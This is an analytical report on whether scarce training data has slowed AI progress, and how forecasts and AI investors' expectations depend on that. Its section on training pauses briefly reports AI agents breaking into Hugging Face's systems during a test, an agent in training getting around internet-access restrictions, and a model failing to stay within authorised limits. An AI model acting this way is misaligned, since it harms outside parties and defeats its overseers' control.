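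Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the faster pace was real. Its researchers fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to runaway growth, to early results on each of four measures of ability. They then scored each curve on how well it predicted the next six months. On three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure was WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line did best there, showing no acceleration or slowdown. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

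The most likely reason for the faster pace is the spread of reinforcement learning, which needs little new human writing, so the index could rise quickly even if a shortage of text was holding back pretraining. Some of the improvement also came from a rapid increase in compute that could not last. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has compute for the later stages of training growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that began with a hundredth of pretraining's compute would catch up in eight months, and after that it could not grow faster than the developer's whole compute budget for long. The index had not slowed by June 2026, when that catch-up should have been largely over, but nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their compute.

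METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. At a 50 per cent success rate, this "time horizon" grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, or about 15 doublings. Epoch AI found that the horizon's growth sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. When a model completes nearly every test task, its score gives little idea of how much longer a task it could manage, so the horizon can no longer show clearly whether progress in the best models is speeding up or slowing down.

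The most direct evidence about data to come from inside a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's unpublished results and interviewing its staff. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

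METR also saw no evidence of a serious constraint in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, a shortage of text will not stop Anthropic before late 2027. But METR said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Readers can't check the conclusion because Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

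Progress can also keep a steady pace while becoming more expensive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. A shortage of text would raise costs in this way, since a developer could keep improving its models only by spending more compute on each improvement. But costs would also rise with unlimited text, because of diminishing returns. To attribute the rising cost to data, someone would have to show that it has risen faster than the scaling law predicts.

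### Whether the benchmarks miss a slowdown

Sceptics reply that benchmarks measure what models can most easily learn. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own test, noting that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A data shortage should do least harm in these subjects, so both sides would expect fast progress there. *General capability* also cautions that a step from 130 to 140 on the index need not be the same increase in ability as a step from 150 to 160, and that the choice of benchmarks depends partly on the models. The way the scale was built therefore matters much more to the claim that progress has doubled in speed than to the claim that it has not stopped, because newer models keep solving problems that older ones could not.

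In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam used results from real work instead. OpenAI had published how often its models completed its own researchers' tasks without help, and they succeeded 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that the models' horizon, the length of task they could complete 80 per cent of the time, was about 15 minutes from January to July 2026, and July alone was little different. By a rule of thumb under which five points on the index double METR's horizon, one of OpenAI's models from that July should have managed tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

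Naam updated this reading in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, after OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method. He found that the horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than in the forecasts he compared it with. He put the horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google.

The gap between benchmarks and real work is large, but it is weak evidence that a shortage of data slowed progress. OpenAI's series begins in January 2026, so it can't show whether models improved faster at these tasks when text was more plentiful. Part of the gap comes from METR's use of generally skilled programmers to time its tasks, since a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Researchers may also give models harder and vaguer work as they improve, which would hold the success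 rate down. But the results fit the shortage argument's prediction that models will do worse where answers can't be checked automatically. Much real research is of this kind, and models seem to do far worse at it than at tests with automatic checks.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives a data-related reason for this. It argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. Learning more from each example would not help, because in most cases the relevant examples don't exist. Simulations would not help either, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. If this is correct, models are short of experience rather than text, and progress outside mathematics and programming will be slow however much web text remains.

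Other writers use the same terms for different problems. Ed Zitron (2026) argues in *AI Is Slowing Down* that the constraint is money, and that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to sustain itself. In *The End of AI Exponentiation*, Kebande (2026) does name limited data as a source of friction from 2025 onwards, alongside compute and energy, but does not measure their effects.

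### Pauses and the missing comparison

Any slowdown from the summer of 2026 onward could also be due to safety concerns, which led AI companies to pause some training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause other training of its most capable models with tools, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra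 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

None of these decisions resulted from a shortage of text, but each could delay a new high score. At 14 points a year, a two-week pause delays progress by about half a point, which is too small to detect given the index's uncertainty of about three points either way. Holding back a model for six months could lower the best public score by seven points, and a reader of the chart might mistake that for a technical limit. The pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning and tool use, so they also interrupted the training that developers would rely on if text ran short.

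Public scores can also understate progress, because companies don't release every model they train. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump, but the internal results rule that out. Any slowdown in the public record after mid-2026 would therefore need checking against models that companies had built but not released.

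A deeper problem is that the fourth premise compares the actual pace with one that nobody can observe. Suppose that with unlimited text the best score would have risen by 18 points a year since 2024. The actual rate of 14 would then include a loss of 4 points a year to scarce data, yet the index would still show much faster progress than the earlier 8. The rate could also be 14 if scarcity had no effect. No developers have unlimited text, so there is no group to compare against. Google has more text than its rivals, but it also has different chips, staff and methods, so a lead or a lag would not isolate the effect of data. Small experiments can control the amount of text, but they have not come near the scale of a leading model.

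The best score rose 12 points in the ten months after GPT-5, which rules out a general halt by 2026. Progress may still have slowed in subjects such as management, diplomacy and literary editing, which neither the index nor METR's horizons track closely enough to show a trend. The record also provides little evidence about the years after 2028, when demand for text is projected to reach the available stock. A large pretraining run could provide a better test if its developer published a forecast beforehand and then disclosed how much fresh text it had used, but the developers with the most compute no longer publish the size of their datasets.

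## How forecasts treat data and how far a shortage would move the date

The record through late 2026 showed no general halt in AI progress, so the case for later dates rests mainly on the effects of a future shortage. The argument's fifth premise, that predicted dates should move later, applies only to forecasts that don't already account for scarce data. Many forecasting models have no separate term for data, though some of the people who run them adjust for scarcity by hand.

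### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasts extend the past trend in models' time horizons. The best models' 50 per cent time horizon was about 17 hours in April 2026. If the target is a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, the horizon must double 3.3 more times, which takes 13 months at one doubling every four months. This calculation doesn't include the supply of training text, but the trend partly reflects it, because the largest training datasets were growing by about 2.4 times a year while the horizon was lengthening. Extending the trend therefore assumes that this growth will continue or that something else will make up for it, as reinforcement learning seems to have done since 2024.

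The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) raises this objection itself. Compute, labour and data can't keep growing at the same rates forever, and slower growth could slow progress below the trend. The paper also describes an even simpler method, which extrapolates revenue. The leading AI companies were taking in about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, a five-thousandfold increase. This method makes no assumption about what data the models would learn from.

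The choice of curve can change the forecast more than any plausible allowance for data. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, prefers a curve on which each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the last. When he replaced it with steady doubling and kept his other settings, the date for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace software engineers, moved five years later, to 2034. Steady doubling at the recent rate of about once every four months gave 2030.

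### Models built on compute

Other forecasters ask how much training an advanced AI would need and when a developer could afford it. They measure training in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer has ten times as much compute, and its new algorithms need a third as much compute for the same result, it has 30 times the effective compute.

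Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is the best-known early forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, she estimated the compute needed to train something like a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson then developed a model, published by Open Philanthropy, of how fast AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, and in the median simulation it took three years. In models like these, a shortage of text can only be represented as slower growth in effective compute, and the forecaster has to decide how much slower.

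Epoch AI acknowledges that its own model, *GATE* (2025), which simulates how investment in AI, automation and economic growth affect each other, leaves out the availability and quality of data. The model does account for limits on energy and even for the heat that very large amounts of computing would release into the environment. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE with median settings predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2034. Users can imitate a data shortage by raising the amount of effective compute that full automation requires, but they would have to choose the size of the increase themselves.

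Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates how large a single training run could get by 2030 under each of four constraints, one of which is data.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

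The researchers concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. But their range for data is by far the widest. Its upper end is more than 3,000 times its lower end, which is below 2 × 10^29. To illustrate the upper end, they counted each image or second of video as 100 tokens and assumed ten passes over the data.

Their estimate for text alone is lower. The indexed web had about 30 times as many tokens as the largest known dataset. A developer who used all of it to train a model 30 times larger could do a run of about 8 × 10^28 operations. With compute growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would grow from that size to 2 × 10^29 in only eight months. So even without video, a lack of text would have set growth back by less than a year by 2030. The 8 × 10^28 figure may be too low because it leaves out synthetic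 data, or too high because it assumes the whole indexed web is usable.

This analysis estimates how large a training run could be but not what the resulting model could do, so it gives no date for advanced AI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also treats compute as the key to progress and mentions data among the other important factors.

### An allowance made by hand

The AI Futures Project's model combines the two approaches. Its forecasters extend a trend in what AI can do to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then project when the leading company will have that much. They treat progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. If AI assistance doubles the speed of research on algorithms, data in the model also improves twice as fast. The model doesn't include a limited stock of text that could run out, or delays while experts write new practice tasks.

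Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, thinks data could be more or less of a constraint than this. In December 2025, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 with his settings. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and because the model might contain unknown mistakes. He guessed that modelling data would lengthen his timeline "a bit", at least if synthetic data proved hard to rely on, but he did not say how much of the year-and-a-half gap was due to data. He gave the same two reasons in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August 2026.

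Kokotajlo also takes the problem seriously but expects less delay from it. He named data efficiency and the ability to keep learning on the job as the two most plausible limits of current methods. He wasn't sure that AI had to overcome either before it could greatly speed up AI research. A company can train its model on the work of all the model's copies, which might make up for how much data the model needs.

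### Surveys and stated odds

Respondents to expert surveys can allow for a data shortage when they choose a date, but the published median doesn't show how many did or by how much. The wording of the question also has a large effect. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The two milestones sound similar, but the 69-year gap between their dates would hide almost any adjustment for data.

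Few people have estimated the probability that a lack of data will slow or stall scaling. The Epoch AI team put the chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei put the chance of stagnation at 10 per cent. These estimates are compatible, since scaling could slow considerably without stagnating. Villalobos and colleagues take Amodei's figure from a 2023 interview by the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Amodei knew more than outsiders about what his company could train on, but he also led a business that depended on investors' confidence in scaling. Both estimates predate the spread of reasoning models.

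Genewein and colleagues list running out of data first among seven possible obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence. They suggest that a shortage might slow progress without stopping it, but they don't give a probability, and they treat the size of all seven obstacles as an open research question.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that a developer's target lies 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute away. More compute adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (about fivefold growth), and better algorithms add 0.5 (about threefold). Both rates are close to current estimates. Together they add 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, so the developer reaches the target in five years.

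If text runs short after two years, the developer will have covered 2.4 orders of magnitude and have 3.6 to go. If the shortage halves what compute contributes, growth falls to 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85 a year, and the rest takes 3.6 ÷ 0.85, or 4.2 years. If extra compute becomes useless without fresh data, only the 0.5 from algorithms remains, and the rest takes 7.2 years.

| Effect of the shortage | Growth after year 2 | Time to target | Delay | Assumed chance |
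|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 5.0 years | 0 | 60% |
| Compute counts for half | 0.85 | 6.2 years | 1.2 years | 30% |
| Compute counts for nothing | 0.5 | 9.2 years | 4.2 years | 10% |

With these chances, the mean delay is 0.3 × 1.24 + 0.1 × 4.2 = 0.79 years, or about nine and a half months. The median delay is zero, because there is a 60% chance of no delay. Both figures correctly summarize the same beliefs, so someone could cite the mean to make the shortage sound serious or the median to make it sound trivial.

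The severe case accounts for more than half of the mean, although it has only a 10 per cent chance. Raising that chance to 20 per cent and lowering the chance of no effect to 50 per cent would increase the mean to about 14 months. The median stays at zero as long as the chance of no effect is above one half, and jumps to 15 months as soon as it falls below that.

### Why the late dates move most

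In the example, the delay equals

(T − s) × loss ÷ remaining growth,

where T is the number of years the target would have taken without a shortage, s is the year in which the shortage begins, "loss" is the yearly growth it removes and "remaining growth" is what is left. In the severe case the fraction is 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4. A target that was five years away moves back by 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 years. One that was ten years away moves back by 8 × 1.4 = 11.2 years, and one that was less than two years away doesn't move at all.

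Real forecasters don't know how far away the target is. Suppose that, before considering training data, a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of reaching it within 1.7 years, a 50 per cent chance within 5 years and a 90 per cent chance within 15. A lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, fits these numbers. Applying the same three cases and their probabilities to this curve gives this result.

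| Chance that the target has arrived | Before allowing for a shortage | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 5.0 years | 5.6 years |
| 90% | 15.0 years | 18.4 years |

The early date does not change, the median date moves seven months later, and the late date moves more than three years later. The median date moves even though the median delay was zero in the first example, because the distance is now uncertain. In some futures where the target would have arrived just before year 5, it now arrives just after.

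Lifland's adjustments in December 2025 followed a similar pattern. He moved the median by a year and a half, but moved the date by which he was 90 per cent confident of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. He did not attribute that change to data alone. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave a more general reason why later timelines tend to be less certain. In its projections, growth in compute and in the number of human researchers slows in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress AI still needs produces a wider range of dates.

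### Whether data and compute can be separated

The example treats compute and algorithms as separate contributions and assumes the shortage reduces only the contribution from compute. It also assumes that this contribution falls to a fixed fraction on a single date. The scaling law with the corrected constants suggests a more gradual decline. A developer who starts from a balanced model and uses 100 times the compute only to make the model larger reaches the same loss as one who uses 20 times the compute and has enough new text. The first two orders of magnitude of compute added after the text runs out are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 orders of magnitude with enough text. However much more compute the developer adds, the total never exceeds the equivalent of about 1.8.

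If this curve replaces the fixed fractions and the developer in the example uses no repeated or synthetic text, it reaches the target after 6.1 years, close to the middle case. But a target twice as far away would take 17.6 years instead of ten. Doubling the distance increases the delay from 1.1 years to 7.6 because extra compute has stopped contributing by then. Repetition and synthetic data would shorten both delays, but nobody has measured by how much at this scale.

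Substitutes might also require a one-time increase in compute and leave growth afterwards unchanged. In Epoch AI's sketch of how this could work, an existing model spends ten times the usual compute on each answer, reasoning step by step, and so produces text as good as that of a model trained with ten times its compute. A developer then trains the larger model on this text. Epoch AI roughly estimates that generating the data would take about as much compute as the training, so the developer would need twice as much in total. Doubling compute is 0.3 orders of magnitude, which in the example delays the target by three months, whether it is five years away or fifty. Epoch AI calls the idea very speculative and warns that the gains may level off when nobody can check the generated text reliably.

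Progress in algorithms may also depend on data. When researchers find that a newer model needs less compute to match an older one, they usually credit better algorithms. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that a large part of this gain may come from better data. If so, a severe shortage could reduce the contributions of both compute and algorithms. If compute contributed nothing and algorithms contributed half as much, the target in the example would take 16.4 years to reach. But a shortage would also push researchers to work on data efficiency, which they had less reason to do while text was plentiful, so the contribution from algorithms could rise instead.

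Finally, the example assumes that compute would otherwise have kept growing. If a lack of electricity had already halved compute's contribution by year 2, the target would have been 6.2 years away even without a shortage of text. A text shortage that limited useful growth in compute to the same halved pace would then cause no further delay. Adding a separate delay for each obstacle therefore exaggerates the total when the obstacles limit the same thing.

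### When AI does the research

The largest uncertainty is how a data shortage would interact with AI that improves AI. Suppose, again as an illustration, that AI can take over much of the research once a developer has covered 4 of the 6 orders of magnitude, and that the contribution from algorithms then rises from 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude a year. Without a shortage, the developer reaches the target in 4.1 years. In the severe case, the developer takes 5.2 years to reach the point where AI takes over and one more year to cover the rest, for a total of 6.2. The delay is 2.1 years, half as long as when AI does not take over the research.

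But a shortage might also leave AI without the experience it needs to take over the research. Progress would then not accelerate, and reaching the target would take 9.2 years, as before. Compared with 4.1 years, that is a delay of 5.1 years. Accounting for AI-assisted research therefore halves the estimated delay if such research arrives despite the shortage, but lengthens the delay if the shortage prevents it.

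Forethought expects data to matter most before that point. Code is abundant, but there are few records of how good researchers choose an experiment or decide to abandon one. If skills learned from one kind of practice don't transfer well to another, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Forethought thinks this might significantly delay the automation of AI research. It also thinks a lack of good web text already held back progress in 2025.

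It is more confident that two shortages of data would slow a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing many more chips. First, current models understand today's methods because people have written millions of posts and programs that use them, but no such examples would exist for a method that an AI invented last month. Second, developers can now improve their data by copying what experts know, but an AI better than the experts would have to create better examples than any that exist.

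Forethought argues that both problems make every step harder by about the same proportion, so progress can still accelerate. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data more than doubled the time that an intelligence explosion takes.

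After that, AI would have to learn ordinary jobs, and Forethought expects it to need as few examples as people do. Four months of recordings from 1,000 people in an occupation would provide more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year. Companies might refuse to share their records, but Forethought expects that many would agree if the resulting AI were kept exclusive to each company.

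Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, rejects this account of AI research. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that research depends on many skills that people learn only through experience, such as running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, a developer would need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. He expects such problems to add several years to the process.

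Reports from companies that make training data support part of his case. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that expert labour is the main limit and that building environments too quickly produces "slop". His company would benefit if environments stayed scarce and valuable, but the market for such experts is small in any case. This evidence is about today's methods, and Davidson, who is now at Forethought, expects AI researchers to find methods that need far less data. He points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The two sides disagree about whether an AI can become good enough at research to find those methods while it still learns as inefficiently as current models do, and neither can settle that by counting tokens.

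### Current dates and why they moved

Published forecasts give dates for very different achievements. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, "weakly general AI" means a single system that can pass a set of tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and an old video game. The "first general AI system" must pass harder tests and also assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, about an AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

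| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date | When given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than most professionals | 2047 | June 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than most professionals | 2050 | June 2026 |

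The institute's dates assume that such an AI arrives before 2100, so the unconditional medians would be later.

A shortage would affect these milestones unequally, partly because practice data is easier to make for programming than for most office work, and partly because the milestones have different dates. The Automated Coder's median date is close to 2028, the median date for demand to reach the stock of text, so a shortage would have little time to delay it. The institute's milestone is two decades later, and in the example even a moderate loss of growth delays a milestone that distant by many years.

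In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier. Its forecasters had added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. This calculation has no term for data either. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

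The group also clarified that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Safety pauses and government limits would therefore add delays that the dates don't include. The forecast itself should account for a data shortage, because that is a technical limit.

Data has played little part in the large revisions to forecasts. When the group replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median date for a slightly more demanding kind of AI programmer became about five years later. The group's breakdown attributes about two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI-assisted research, one to slower projected growth in compute and staff, one to the need for compute to run experiments, and one to other changes in settings. It does not list scarce text as a factor. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder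 earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. One of their reasons was a new version of METR's measurements. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but with newer figures it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected.

Lifland's move from late 2030 to mid-2032 is the exception, since he named data as one of the causes. Adding nine months for scarce text to his mid-2032 date would count part of that delay twice. GATE's 2034 date includes no allowance for data, so adjusting it would not count any delay twice, although the size of the adjustment would still depend on guesses like the 60, 30 and 10 per cent in the example.

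## What investors have been led to expect and how much of it rests on continued progress

A delay in advanced AI should worry investors only if they invested expecting it to arrive sooner. The argument's sixth premise is that they did. But an investor in an AI company may be counting on better models arriving on schedule, fast revenue growth, or the arrival of general AI, and any one of these expectations could fail while the others are met.

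### Who has encouraged which expectation

Developers encourage investors to expect regular improvement. Anthropic made its case in a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, which it filed in October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). According to an AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie, the company says that each new version of its Claude model has increased sales, and that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of one quarter's revenue. In a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi describes the core business plan as AI that improves AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals without this. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but has warned that a financial crash could follow if it did, because investors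 have put in their money expecting it to continue.

Companies also encourage investors to expect fast revenue growth. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the company's annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, though it expects its growth rate to decline. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at the same pace. An analysis cited in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* finds that the company would need roughly $1 trillion in annual revenue within a decade to justify its share price. Starting from the third-quarter pace, that would take growth of about 31 per cent a year for ten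 years.

The best-known claim that AI investment depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, who wrote in October 2025 that nothing short of AGI would justify the investment proposed for the coming decade. Cahn was criticising the spending, so his claim describes what investors would need to believe for the sums to make sense, and is poor evidence that investors in general expect AGI.

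After companies reported their first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion of planned capital spending for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up 77 per cent in a year. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), Cahn assumed that companies selling AI services need revenue of twice what the data centres cost. If the four companies kept spending $725 billion a year, all of it on AI, the industry would eventually need about $1.45 trillion of yearly revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue and OpenAI's, which Axios put near $70 billion in September 2026, add up to less than a tenth of that.

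But the cloud companies also use their data centres for advertising, search and ordinary business computing, and they earn AI revenue of their own. Cahn's conclusion is about the spending planned for the next decade, much of which is not yet under contract. Even if he is right, a company that noticed slower progress in time could cancel its plans before losing money on them.

OpenAI has already scaled back its plans once. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, CNBC reported, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The second figure covers a shorter period, but the yearly average still fell by about a third, from $175 billion to roughly $120 billion.

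### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic is the best case to examine because it is the first leading AI developer to publish full accounts. It amended its prospectus on 2 November to add third-quarter results, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the main figures. The first-quarter results in the table are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

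| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | | loss of $1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 144% | profit of $0.97 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | loss of $0.57 billion |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the third-quarter gain by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without them, the gain would have been about $6 billion.

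The company attributes the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including $9.8 billion in the third quarter. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore dropped from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third.

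Anthropic's costs are much more predictable than its income. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Kahn reports that it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver as of June. Its commitments to suppliers, under the November amendment, came to about $895.4 billion.

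### Why the press reported different totals

Newspapers published very different totals for these commitments because they counted different contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch in the New York Times added up everything in the October prospectus and reached $807 billion. Their total includes a $110 billion deal with Amazon that runs until 2036 and a deal to rent capacity from SpaceX through 2029, which Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares the same total, which MarketWatch also calculated, with an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion. Reuters had said that about 80 per cent of the $518 billion was for commitments that Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of use.

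National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) finds two totals in the amendment itself, $320.0 billion in the table of contractual obligations and $895.4 billion in aggregate. The aggregate includes contracts signed after 30 September, and probably leases on equipment that suppliers have yet to deliver. A further amendment on 10 November raised the aggregate to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

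| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $320.0 billion | National Law Review | Obligations table in the November amendment |
| $417 billion | TechCentral.ie (AFP) | Firm payments to rent chips and servers |
| about $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi | Cloud contracts, mostly impossible to cancel |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts with the main suppliers |
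| $518 billion | Reuters, cited by IBTimes UK | Planned spending over a decade, about 80% of it fixed |
| up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| up to $807 billion | Muppidi and Hirsch | All listed contracts, including cancellable ones |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |

The lower estimates of firm payments are close, at about $414 billion (80 per cent of the Reuters total) and $417 billion (AFP). These fixed payments would be the hardest to avoid if Anthropic's revenue fell short of expectations. The $895.4 billion total is a better measure of how much growth the company is preparing for. It excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects it might pay under arrangements with no fixed amount, the National Law Review reports.

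### How slower progress could turn into losses

The path from slower progress to losses begins with competitors. The performance of open models, which anyone can download and run, trails that of the best closed models by only about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted by TechCentral.ie. If the leaders slowed while their followers kept their pace, the time until the gap closed would be

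lead ÷ (1 − leaders' speed as a share of followers' speed).

A four-month lead would disappear in eight months if the leaders moved half as fast as their followers, and in 16 months if they moved three-quarters as fast.

A shortage of text could cause this kind of uneven slowdown. Developers all draw on much the same web text, so those with the largest training runs would run short first. The makers of open models, whose largest disclosed datasets are less than a tenth of the effective stock, would have years of ordinary scaling left and could narrow the gap. However, a shortage could protect the leaders if progress depends on practice tasks written by experts or on the records of millions of paying users, because companies with money and customers can get data that their competitors can't download.

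The price of an AI model falls once rivals offer one as good. Morningstar, an investment research company, found that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell 97 per cent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. Developers have survived this because customers keep moving to better and more expensive models. If better models stopped arriving, falling prices would affect more of what developers sell.

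Some customers already buy on price. At Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to different models, the share of text handled by open models rose from 13 per cent in April 2026 to more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to send routine work to cheap models and pay for the best one for hard tasks, which is where Anthropic's lead matters.

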